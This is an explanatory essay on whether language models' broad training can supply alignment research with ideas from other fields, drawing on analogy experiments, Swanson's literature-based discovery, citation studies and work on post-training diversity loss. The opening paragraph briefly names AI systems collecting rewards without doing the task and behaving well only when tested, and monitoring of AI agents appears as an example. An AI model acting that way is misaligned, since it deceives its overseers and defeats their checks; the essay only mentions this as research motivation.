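# Can AI systems' broad training supply ideas that alignment researchers missed?

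## Background: knowing an idea and noticing that it applies

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching. Its problems include preventing systems from collecting rewards without doing the intended task, overseeing work that is too long or difficult for people to check, and detecting systems that behave well only when tested. Other disciplines have worked for much longer on problems that look similar. Control engineers deal with machines that drift from their set point, economists with employees whose interests differ from their employer's, and security engineers with insiders who may turn hostile. Alignment researchers have probably not picked up everything useful from these disciplines, and some writers hope that AI systems, trained on far more text than any person could read, will supply what they missed.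 An import is an idea, method or result that someone takes from another field and adapts to alignment. The field it comes from is the source field, and alignment, where the problem lies, is the target field.

The hope that AI systems can supply missed ideas rests on how developers train language models. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from a large and mixed collection of web pages, books, papers and computer code. To predict the next line of a control theory textbook well, the model has to learn a good deal of control theory, even though nobody teaches it the subject. The same goes for tort law, immunology and the alignment literature. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* that wide knowledge and the abstract relations encoded in language, both of which help people draw analogies, are central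 to what a model learns at this stage. In post-training, the next stage, developers shape how the model answers and acts through worked examples, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for success at a task. This mostly affects how the model uses its knowledge, including how it interprets a request, how long it works and which of many possible answers it gives first.

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. A developer gives a language model a research problem, a computer to run code on and usually some measure of success. The model suggests an approach, writes the code, trains or tests another model, examines the results and decides what to try next, as such agents did in experiments in 2026. An agent that only carries out other people's proposals saves labour but adds no new ideas to the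 field. It could add some if it chose its own approaches and applied what it learned in pretraining to the problem.

That proviso is the difficult part. A person or an AI system may know an idea but never notice that it applies to the problem at hand, or may notice and then apply it badly. Psychologists have measured knowing, noticing and applying separately in people. Of the three, pretraining most clearly supplies the knowledge.

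### The radiation problem and the fortress

The standard demonstration uses a puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A ray will destroy the tumour at high intensity, but will also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. At low intensity, the ray harms neither. How can the doctor destroy the tumour and spare the tissue? One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they reach high intensity only where they meet.

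Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story with the same solution. A general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Many roads radiate from the fortress, and the country's dictator has mined them so that small groups can pass but a large force will set off the mines. The general splits his army into small groups and sends one down each road so that they all arrive at the same time.

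Three of the five experiments in the paper give the rates that matter here, counting complete and partial versions of the converging-rays answer:

| Experiment | Without the fortress story | With the story, no hint | With the story, after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| II: story on paper in front of the student | 8% | not tested | 76% |
| IV: story memorised along with two unrelated ones | not tested | 20% | 92% |
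| V: story memorised on its own | 10% | 41% (read before the problem), 35% (read midway through it) | 76% in all |

Experiment IV most cleanly separates knowing an idea from noticing that it applies. Gick and Holyoak had all 27 students memorise the fortress story. The two groups differed only in one sentence of their instructions, which told one group that a story they had read might give them a hint. Both groups remembered the story equally well, recalling 32 to 34 of its 43 component statements. Eleven of the 12 students who saw the extra sentence found the answer, compared with three of the 15 who did not. Two of those three gave only partial answers and said they had never thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one student noticed the connection unaided.

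These groups were small, and the authors warned against generalising from one puzzle and a handful of stories. Experiment V was an easier test, since there was no other story to distract people. Even there, people who were interrupted in the middle of the radiation problem to learn the fortress story often went back to the problem without seeing that the story could help.

In the follow-up, *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) asked whether people do better with an abstract pattern to work from than with a single story. Holyoak and Koh (1987) summarise the results of both papers in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*. About 10% of students solved the problem with no story, about 30% with the story but no hint, and about 75% in a typical experiment once they had the hint. Since some students would have solved it anyway, perhaps one in five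 used the story unprompted. In the 1983 experiments, students who read two stories with converging forces and wrote down how they were alike did better, both before and after the hint, than students who had only one such story. FORRT's *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1983 work, from 2023. It concerns a related finding, that stating the principle in words alongside a pair of stories improves transfer, and not the gap between hint and no hint.

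Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, explained that solving the problem before the hint requires both noticing that an earlier story is relevant and applying it, while solving it after the hint requires only applying it. In their first experiment, two of the groups read two relevant stories, but only one of these groups had to compare them. Before the hint, 47% of the group that compared the stories succeeded, against 16% of the group that didn't. After the hint, the figures were 68% and 74%. Comparing the stories therefore seems to have helped people notice that they were relevant, but to have done little to help people apply them.

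The gain disappeared when the researchers put half an hour and an unrelated questionnaire between the stories and the problem. Success before the hint fell to 11% with comparison and 10% without, which is what one expects of people who have read no story. A hint still brought the totals to 71% and 58%. In later experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak got unprompted success after a week's delay, but it took three stories, detailed questions that directed readers to the relevant features, and a small rewording of the radiation problem to emphasize what it shared with the stories.

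Applying an idea can also go wrong, and the 1980 experiments contain two cases. In one, a general splits his army among the roads in order to stage a parade that the whole country can see. The manoeuvre is identical, but the problem it solves has little in common with the doctor's, and only 49% of students got from that story to converging rays even with a hint. In the other, students had to work out for themselves how to take the fortress, and many suggested sending small groups one after another down the same road. Of those, 42% went on to propose spreading the radiation over time, against 14% of the rest. That proposal fails, because the rays still act on the tumour and the healthy tissue alike. (The instructions asked for every idea, including bad ones, so some of these students may have known it.)

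A good analogy also seems to make people think of fewer alternatives. Students with the fortress story in front of them offered 1.17 other solutions on average, compared with 2.12 for students with no story.

### Surface and structural similarity

Holyoak and Koh studied two kinds of similarity between problems to explain why people miss connections that they can easily use once somebody points them out. One of their stories illustrates both kinds. In it, the filament of an expensive sealed lightbulb has broken. A strong laser could fuse the filament but would shatter the glass, and a weak laser would do nothing, so the repairers aim several weak lasers at the filament from different sides.

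The resemblance between a laser and an X-ray is a surface similarity, meaning a likeness in features that don't affect whether the solution works. The fragile glass around the filament and the healthy tissue around the tumour both rule out using one strong beam. This is a structural similarity, meaning a likeness in features the solution depends on.

The researchers then varied surface and structural similarity independently. They replaced the lasers with ultrasound, which weakens the surface similarity, or replaced the fragile glass with a shortage of powerful machines, which weakens the structural similarity. Before any hint, 69% of students solved the radiation problem after the original story, 38% after the ultrasound version, 33% after the version with weak machines and 13% when both had changed. After the hint, the surface change no longer mattered (68% with lasers, 64% with ultrasound),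 but the structural change still did (78% with fragile glass, 54% with weak machines). Surface similarity therefore has a large effect on whether people think of an earlier idea, but very little effect on whether they can use it.

Holyoak and Koh explain this by supposing that each feature of a problem weakly activates the memories that share it, and that a memory comes to mind when enough of these activations add up. An idea from a distant field shares few surface features with the problem, almost by definition, so it is less likely to come to mind however well it fits. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, describe the same pattern across a wider literature, in which people generally map an earlier case onto a new problem well once they have the case in mind, but often fail to retrieve it in a new context.

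Alignment differs on the surface from the fields it might borrow from about as much as fortresses differ from tumours. For example, a paper on inspecting nuclear materials and a paper on monitoring AI agents share almost no nouns. If models retrieve ideas as people do, many useful ideas they learn from broad training will go unused.

Liu and colleagues asked people and seven language models from 2024 and 2025 to invent features for everyday products, either by starting from an unmet need or by borrowing a property from a randomly chosen source, such as a cactus for a backpack. Borrowing made people's ideas more original. The models' ideas were already more original on average, and borrowing did not improve them overall, though the most highly rated models did gain when the source was remote enough. People tended to carry over the source's surface features, while models tended to carry over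 its structure or function. This is some reason to expect models to be good at applying a distant idea. It is weaker evidence about whether they would notice that one applies, because the experimenters supplied the source, and a new feature for a backpack does not have to solve a stated problem the way a radiation treatment does.

### Four degrees of prompting

A claim that a model "came up with" an idea from another field therefore means little until one knows how much help it had. Suppose a company runs thousands of AI agents and its staff can inspect only one action in a hundred. Economists and mathematicians have studied inspection games, which are models of an inspector with few checks to spend and another party who gains by cheating if no check comes. A researcher could put the company's problem to a model in four ways, with increasing help:

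1. State the problem and nothing else.
2. State the problem and tell the model to look outside alignment research.
3. Name the field, and ask what economics has to offer.
4. Describe inspection games, and ask the model to adapt them.

If the model arrives at inspection games when given only the problem, that is unprompted transfer, because the model has both noticed that the idea applies and applied it. Each hint added to the prompt leaves less for the model to notice, and once the prompt names the idea, the model only has to apply it. A researcher who can already name the right idea does not need a model to discover it, though help in adapting it may still be valuable. A researcher can easily tell a model to look elsewhere without knowing the answer, so a model that needs only that instruction would still be very useful.

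The psychologists' hint does not fit neatly into this list, because it was vague about the analogy but pointed to three short stories that the students had just memorised. Gick and Holyoak suspected that the students tried each story in turn, and added that this would be impractical in ordinary life, where almost anything in memory might be relevant. A model told to "consider other fields" is in a situation much closer to ordinary life, so the 92% in their fourth experiment is a poor guide to how well that instruction will work. The wording of the bare problem can also supply much of the hint, for example if the researcher describes the agents as "parties who may cheat between inspections".

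### What it means to have missed an idea

The word "missed" can also cover different cases. Alignment researchers may never have considered an idea, may have adopted it years after it was available in the source field, or may have considered it and rejected it.

It is hard to show that researchers never considered an idea, because a literature search finds only what people wrote down, often under another name. Late adoption is easier to date, and in that case the field lost time. Late adoption also complicates any test of a model, because once alignment papers discuss the idea, a model trained on those papers can repeat it without drawing on another field. If researchers rejected an idea, they had a reason, possibly a good one, and a model that proposes it again adds something only if it answers the objection or if circumstances have changed.

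A student whom Gick and Holyoak recorded thinking aloud shows how easily these histories can be confused. The student had read the fortress story and considered giving several treatments with a low-intensity ray, but rejected this because weak rays do not affect the tumour in the problem. Later, the experimenter suggested going back to the story. The student then proposed sending weak rays from many directions to meet at the tumour, and called it "a whole new solution". A reader who searched the transcript for low-intensity rays would conclude that the student had considered the idea and rejected it. But the student's objection, though correct for the first proposal, does not apply to rays that converge.

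## The case that broad training will supply missing ideas

The economist Robin Hanson has put the hopeful case most directly, in a blog essay on language models as polymaths. He starts with a complaint about clever amateurs he has long known who like abstract argument. They include the rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping movements that produced many of the early alignment researchers. Those near universities mostly learn concepts that an academic discipline already uses, while the rest tend to take theirs from online thinkers, who more often invent their own. Hanson grants that invented concepts are fertile but thinks they are less reliable, and that these communities trust them too much because they trust insiders so much more than outsiders. On AI risk, he believes that new concepts have led them astray and that they would "do better with vetted abstractions from biology,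 culture, or economics".

Hanson also criticises universities. He says each discipline has an expert version of its ideas and a simpler version that outsiders know, and people in other disciplines tend to reject the expert version wherever it differs from the simple one. When academics hold an event on the overlap between two fields, they invite the most prestigious people from each, and the few who specialise in the overlap usually have less prestige. As a result, he says, beliefs in one field often contradict beliefs in another.

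He proposes that language models take pairs of distant fields, check for conflicts in what they have learned about the two, replace the conflicting views with more consistent ones, and repeat. He concedes that models may not yet reason well enough for this, but thinks it is worth trying.

This plan avoids much of the difficulty with noticing. A program that works through a list of fields will include immunology in a prompt, so the model does not have to think of it on its own. Hanson's argument could therefore hold even if models never look outside a problem's own literature unprompted. The hope that an automated alignment researcher will do so on its own needs separate evidence.

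The plan also has weaknesses. When economists and alignment writers contradict each other, we can't tell from the contradiction alone which side is wrong, and economists tested their ideas on firms and employees, who differ from AI systems in ways that may matter. Hanson's account of the two versions of each field also suggests a risk with models, which are trained on popular accounts as well as textbooks and could carry over an idea without the conditions that experts attach to it. And if academics ignore colleagues who work between fields, they may also ignore a model's suggestions, though this is less of a worry in alignment, at least where an agent can run the experiment and show the result.

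In *Building an AI Polymath*, Shirley Ho (2026) makes a similar case for the natural sciences. She describes science as split into silos and wants a single model that learns across them, but she thinks it will need to train on measurements from telescopes, medical scanners and other instruments as well as on papers and code. She reports small and medium-scale tests in which training on biological fluids or ocean simulations improved a model's later work on aerodynamics or astrophysics. This is transfer between fields, but of an easy kind, because the same conservation laws govern all these fluids. Economics and alignment research share no such equations. However, most of what alignment might borrow from economics or security engineering is already in text.

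### How insular is alignment writing?

Hanson presents his charge against writers on AI risk as a judgement from experience. One could check it by sorting the citations in a large set of alignment papers and forum posts by discipline, then comparing the result with other young fields. Published studies have measured related things, but evidence on the question itself is limited.

Several of them map the field from inside. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found that research increased sharply from 2015, and *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) found several subfields developing in parallel. For *What holds AI safety together?*, social science PhD students traced co-authorship across 200 papers by 1,815 authors and found that over 95% of the authors belonged to one connected network. They also considered analysing citations but gave up, partly because they found no convincing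 way to weight citations over time in a field of posts and preprints.

Two larger studies measure how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, a neighbouring field that focuses on present harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. By their keyword count, though, about half of the researchers with at least two papers had touched on both subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,555 papers for how far they engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 59 papers seriously tried to combine the two fields' concerns, and safety papers were more likely to do so than ethics papers.

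Neither study gives a baseline for judging these figures. Most papers in any specialty ignore most neighbouring specialties, and a paper on measuring deception in a model may not need to discuss fairness in hiring. Distance from AI ethics is also weak evidence of distance from control theory or biology.

The evidence on citations to other disciplines comes from the larger fields around alignment, and it is mixed. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, analysed about 77,000 papers on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Their index of how widely the field spreads its citations across disciplines fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, its lowest value. Yet *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that a fifth of the literature cited by AI and machine learning papers comes from engineering, including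 control and systems engineering, and that the mix of disciplines has hardly changed over time. An alignment researcher trained in machine learning may therefore come from a field that cites some engineering and whose language branch cites other disciplines less and less widely.

In Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers in natural language processing complain about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network compute. They say the newcomers ignore mainstream venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. According to the article, safety researchers outside universities gave David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, their reasons for not publishing in the usual places, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." But the article also describes a paper that warned researchers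 studying scheming in AI systems not to repeat the mistakes of ape-language research fifty years earlier. In that case, people applied a lesson from a distant field without a model's help.

So the charge is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Even a careful count of citations would settle only part of the question, because researchers can know an idea without citing it, and a discipline that nobody cites may have nothing to offer.

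### Counting the intersections

Hanson justifies his habit of learning many fields by counting the pairs they form. Someone who knows N fields can look for useful connections in N(N−1)/2 pairs, so the opportunities grow roughly with the square of N. With 40 fields, there are 780 pairs.

Only 39 of those 780 pairs include any given field, however, so someone who wants to help alignment benefits from far fewer pairs than someone free to contribute anywhere. Learning a forty-first field adds 40 pairs, but only one involves alignment. An institute could cover every pair in a single conference by inviting one specialist from each of the other 39 disciplines. The case for models would be weak if it rested on pairs of fields.

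The case is much stronger for pairs of ideas. Suppose, with invented but modest numbers, that each of the 39 other fields has 1,000 ideas that might travel, and that alignment has 100 open problems. There are then 3.9 million ways to pair an idea with a problem. A person who spent one minute on each pairing, for 2,000 hours a year, would need more than 32 years, and would first have to learn 39,000 ideas. A thousand copies of a model working at the same pace would finish in under three days. A specialist at the conference would mention whatever came to mind, which depends heavily on surface similarity, as Holyoak and Koh found. The model has time to consider pairings that nobody would think to raise.

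Pairing known ideas with known problems also has limits. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* points out that systems built on pairs of established concepts favour topics already common in the literature and may miss emerging ones. Pairing can also miss opportunities that involve three or more concepts.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

The best evidence that published research contains valuable connections nobody has noticed comes from medicine and predates language models. In 1986 Don Swanson of the University of Chicago published a hypothesis drawn from other people's papers. It linked dietary fish oil to Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up too readily, often in the cold. There were about 2,000 articles on the disease and about 1,000 on dietary fish oil.

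Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, label the parts of the reasoning A, B and C. A is fish oil, C is Raynaud's disease, and B is a topic that appears in the literature on both, such as blood viscosity.

1. The fish oil literature reported that eicosapentaenoic acid, a component of fish oil, can make blood less viscous. This links A to B.
2. The Raynaud's literature reported abnormally viscous blood in some patients. This links B to C.
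3. The two literatures did not cite each other, and other papers did not cite them together, so it was possible that nobody had considered them side by side.
4. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease.

Blood viscosity was one of several such links. Two years later, medical researchers reported the first clinical trial to show a benefit. In 1988 Swanson connected magnesium deficiency with migraine through eleven indirect links. By 1996 more than a dozen research groups had reported a deficiency in migraine patients or an improvement with magnesium.

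The chain of reasoning proves nothing by itself, because fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might be a result of the disease. Swanson and Smalheiser acknowledge this and say their purpose is to draw attention to a connection that may be worth investigating. They call the connection "undiscovered" only in the sense that they found no sign of it in print.

Over ten years they found seven examples. In two of these, both concerning Alzheimer's disease, the literatures on A and C already referred to each other but still contained links that nobody had pointed out. There was evidence that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but one of these links suggested that it could also worsen patients' cognitive problems. An idea imported into alignment might likewise give researchers a reason to distrust a method they already like.

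Swanson and Smalheiser also wrote software for the search. A user chose a problem, C, and the program could suggest candidates for A. Given both, it compared the titles of articles about A with those about C in a database of 8 million records, dropped about 5,000 common words, and listed the remaining words that appeared in both sets. A person then read the matching titles and judged whether the matches meant anything. Swanson and Smalheiser said this took a high level of expertise in the subject.

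A language model should do better than the software at one step, because it can compare what the papers mean, whereas the software needed the same word in both sets of titles. But medicine also made the task easier in ways that better reading can't reproduce. Viscosity is the same physical quantity in both literatures, and a trial can test the conclusion on patients. If B is "trust" or "incentive", an economist and an alignment researcher may mean different things by it, and the connection can fail without anyone noticing. Swanson and Smalheiser also chose which seven examples to report, so the examples show that such connections exist but not how many candidates a searcher must discard to find one.

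### What happens to unusual combinations

Studies of citations cover far more cases. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analysed 17.9 million papers from all scientific fields. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often researchers cite the two together with how often they would by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the citation network. They used a paper's typical pair to measure how conventional it is overall, and the rarest tenth of its pairs to check whether it contains anything unusual. They counted a paper as a "hit" if it was in the top 5% for citations over its first eight years.

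| Most of the references | Some unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | 9.11% hits | 5.82% hits |
| Less conventional | 5.33% hits | 2.05% hits |

The most successful papers thus had a very familiar base with a few unusual pairings added. Impact peaked between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality. A paper that imports one result from inspection theory into an otherwise ordinary study of AI monitoring would have roughly this profile. But the best mix may depend on what counts as success. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) found that papers were most likely to disrupt a line of research, rather than consolidate it, when their combinations were highly atypical.

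*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) instead measured surprise with a model that predicts which keywords and which cited journals will appear together in next year's papers. The study scored each paper by how improbable its combinations were. Here a hit was a paper in the top 10% for citations in its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising keyword combinations were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits. Those with the most surprising combinations of cited journals were about four times as likely, and those with both were about five times as likely. Nearly half of the papers with both were hits.

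They also asked who writes such papers. The strongest predictor was what they call an expedition, in which researchers publish in a venue far from their usual fields. The most extreme expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits. Varied careers and mixed teams also predicted success, but less strongly. This supports half of the hopeful case, since outsiders who bring a surprising approach to another field's problem do seem to matter. It fits less well with Hanson's ideal of one mind that knows everything, because a broadly trained model resembles a person with a very varied career at least as much as it resembles a visiting specialist.

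None of this shows that combining distant ideas causes success. Shi and Evans call for experiments on that question, and they note that their data contain only papers that passed peer review. Leaving out unpublished attempts could matter a great deal. For example, insiders and outsiders might each make 1,000 attempts at a problem. Journals might publish 500 of the insiders' papers, of which 50 become hits, and 20 of the outsiders' papers, of which seven become hits. The outsiders would then succeed 3.5 times as often among published papers (35% against 10%), but only about a seventh as often per attempt (0.7% against 5%). Nobody knows the real numbers of attempts, but the per-attempt rate is the more relevant one for an AI system that generates ideas in bulk, because no reviewer has filtered most of its ideas.

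Citations are also an uncertain measure of worth, because a paper that addresses two fields has two audiences who might cite it, whether or not it is better. Earlier studies of interdisciplinary research gave conflicting results, according to *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*. One found that interdisciplinary physics programmes in the Netherlands had less impact than programmes at the core of physics, though the gap narrowed with measures of relative impact.

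### Most combinations are worthless

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that there are too many possible combinations. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote of a "combinatorial explosion" of unnoticed connections, and most such connections are trivial or false. Researchers may have avoided these intersections because they usually found nothing there.

The invented numbers from earlier show how much this matters. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the 3.9 million pairings is a good idea, which makes 390, and that a judge accepts all of these but also 1% of the bad ones. The judge will then accept about 39,000 bad ideas, so a researcher who takes up an accepted idea has roughly a 1% chance of having a good one. For that chance to reach one half, the judge could accept at most about one in 10,000 bad ideas.

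An optimist could answer that 390 good ideas would be remarkable for a young field, and that bad ideas are now easier to rule out. An automated researcher can discard many of them with a quick experiment, whereas Swanson had to wait for a clinical trial. A second check that also lets through 1% of bad ideas would reduce the 39,000 bad ideas to about 390, if its mistakes were independent of the judge's. Asking the same model twice would not meet that condition, because a model that wrongly accepts an analogy once will probably accept it again.

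## The case that models keep to the familiar literature

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a guest why language models had never made a new connection that led to a discovery, although they had memorised nearly everything people have written. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and would see a cure. Swanson made a similar connection between fish oil and Raynaud's disease using only a few thousand articles.

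The economist Alex Tabarrok took up the question in the February 2025 Marginal Revolution post *Dwarkesh's Question*. He recalled his 2023 quip, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them", and said it had become "less clear". He added that Patel had reported no good answers. If the quip is right, models can make the connections but don't notice them unprompted, which would be easy to fix.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was more pessimistic. According to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says* (2025), he called what models do "manifold filling", meaning that they fill in the blanks between existing facts. He wanted systems that question their own training data and take counterintuitive approaches. But an idea imported from another field usually fills a blank between existing facts, as Swanson's hypothesis did, so alignment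 could gain a good deal from a model that only filled in such blanks.

### Gwern's diagnosis and the daydreaming loop

In the essay *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern Branwen tries to explain the lack of discoveries by pointing to two differences between models and human researchers. One is that developers normally freeze a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, when training ends. The model then can't learn from its own work. Gwern compares it to a person with amnesia who can't form new memories, and he knows of no such person who has produced anything new and important.

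The other difference is that people never stop thinking. A pun, a worry about the stove or, very occasionally, a brilliant idea comes to mind while they are doing something else, often about a subject they haven't considered for years. A model runs only when somebody gives it a task. Gwern suggests that the brain may be testing random pairs of memories in the background, and he proposes that developers build something similar:

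1. Draw two concepts at random from a store.
2. Prompt a model to find a link that isn't obvious, for example by asking whether the two concepts solve a similar problem in different domains.
3. Prompt a critic to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the good results to the store, where later draws can combine them with something else.

The loop depends on criticism being easier than invention, just as people can laugh at a pun they could not have made. It would also be expensive, because nearly all pairs of facts are useless. Gwern guesses from the human case that background search might cost up to 20 times as much as the useful work, but he also writes that a good solution might cost a hundred times more per task. He measured neither figure. He doubts that the search can be made cheaper by restricting it to facts relevant to the user, because the most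 distant facts may be the important ones.

For alignment, though, a developer could search much more efficiently by fixing only one of the two concepts. In the invented example from earlier, one store holds 39,000 ideas from other fields and 100 alignment problems. A random draw of two items would pair an outside idea with an alignment problem about once in 200 tries. Starting each draw from an alignment problem would avoid nearly all the wasted draws without excluding any outside idea, however distant.

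The premise that models make no discoveries is no longer true. In 2026, AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and at least one result, on the unit distance problem in geometry, drew on a distant branch of mathematics. Models can therefore make discoveries even though their weights are frozen and they don't think in the background.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. People chose those mathematical problems and set the models to work on them, which fits Tabarrok's quip quite well. Finding a connection that answers a question nobody has asked still requires something like Gwern's loop. We also can't tell from a few successes how often a model will use a distant idea. It could do so on one problem in a hundred and offer the standard approach on the rest. The sceptic's case is now best put as a claim about what models do by default, and it rests on several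 known features of how they learn and answer.

### Common answers come first

In pretraining, a model's penalty for each word is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that word. Its average penalty is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that 99 of every 100 documents about some oversight problem recommend more human reviewers, and one recommends a scheme based on inspection games. A perfectly trained model that simply continues such documents will give the familiar answer, more reviewers, 99% of the time. If a researcher asks 100 times, there is a 63% chance that inspection games come up at least once.

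These frequencies don't depend on which proposal is better. The unusual idea also appears more often here than an idea from another field that alignment researchers have really missed, which would appear in none of the 100 documents. A model can still produce such an idea by generalising, but nothing in the documents about that problem makes this likely.

This is an obstacle to noticing, and it disappears once the prompt describes inspection games.

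Few experiments isolate this effect from later training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published every stage of training. The study sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. Before any post-training, the 16 answers amounted to only about 3.4 distinct ones, by a measure that counts near-duplicates as one. This figure probably makes pretraining look narrower than it is, because many of the tasks have one right answer and the sampling settings favoured likely words.

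Longer reasoning could help a model get past familiar ideas, depending on how the model uses it. If the model writes down five obvious approaches and sets them aside, an unusual sixth becomes more likely, because the model is now continuing a text in which the obvious ones are already ruled out. Using the same space to elaborate the first approach makes the familiar answer even more likely.

### Post-training narrows the range

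*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that finished models repeat themselves. The researchers collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended chatbot requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They scored how close the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical and randomly paired answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, a Chinese model and an American one both wrote "with bold, eye-catching" when describing a line of iPhone cases.

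Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will always resemble each other more than answers to different requests. Even among pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, they found that 20% to 32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang's pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question. Nobody collected human answers for comparison.

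Their reanalysis of one example suggests what a researcher might see when asking for alignment ideas. They asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The other answers varied widely, including pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers, though much of that variety came from models that offered several metaphors. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Somebody who reads only one answer will probably get the river. Changing the prompt raised the measured diversity.

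Jiang and colleagues did not test which stage of training causes the repetition. Karouzos and colleagues did, by comparing three versions of Olmo 3 that began from the same pretrained model. Developers trained the Think version to reason in writing before it answers, and the Instruct version to answer directly. Both learned first from example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally from rewards for success. The RL-Zero versions received only the rewards. The table gives the change in diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity:

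| Version | Examples | Preferences | Rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Post-training evidently doesn't reduce variety by itself, since the RL-Zero models kept nearly all of theirs. The choice of examples seems to matter more. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million worked answers that came from only two other AI models. The Instruct model started from the Think model after that stage, and training it on examples from more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Even a small source can set a habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The paper also cites a study that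 places the loss of diversity at the preference stage, so the cause probably varies from model to model.

Training on human preferences can narrow a model's range of answers even if the raters judge quality accurately. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that raters tend to prefer answers to which a pretrained model already assigns high probability, even between equally correct answers, a tendency called typicality bias. Suppose raters reward an answer by q + α log p, where q is its quality, p is its probability under the pretrained model, and α is the strength of the bias. Developers usually train the model to maximize reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from its starting point. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to p^(1 + α/β) × e^(q/β).

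If α equals β, training squares the odds between two equally good answers. The 99-to-1 odds against inspection games become 9,801 to 1, and the chance of seeing the idea at least once in 100 attempts falls from 63% to about 1%. More data from the same raters won't help, because the trainer has already estimated their taste correctly. But post-training doesn't always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also found that training on examples can make a model's answers too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

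Narrowing mainly impairs noticing unusual approaches, because it makes them less likely to appear. It may well help with applying them. Judges preferred stories by the Think and Instruct models to stories by the pretrained model more than 97% of the time, while RL-Zero, which kept its variety, won only about half of its comparisons. Some of the lost variety was error. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the lost diversity remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a programming test. Alignment proposals have no answer key, so nobody can measure how much of their lost variety is error.

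Written reasoning, at least in the form these models learned, does not restore the lost variety. The Think model's final answers were about as uniform as the Instruct model's. Switching off the Think model's reasoning left diversity unchanged on nearly every task and lowered accuracy, by as much as 32% on the hardest. The researchers did not test whether a model would give more varied answers if it reasoned for much longer or was told to consider alternatives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such instruction, verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers with a probability for each and then draws one from the list.

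In the hopeful case, a thousand copies of a model would consider millions of pairings. That plan works if each copy gets its own pairings, but copies given only the same problem may repeatedly produce the same few proposals. Mixing models from different companies would help less than one might expect. Automated alignment researchers have shown some of this convergence when left to choose their own approach.

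### Facts learned apart

Swanson's reasoning joined a fact from one literature to a fact from another. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran a simple test of whether models can do this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They invented facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models on these facts in separate documents, then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. This is a two-hop question because the model has to get from Russ to Hay and then from Hay to Showing. The training also included 450 worked cases of the same kind, so the models had seen what to do. The test used 243 other cases.

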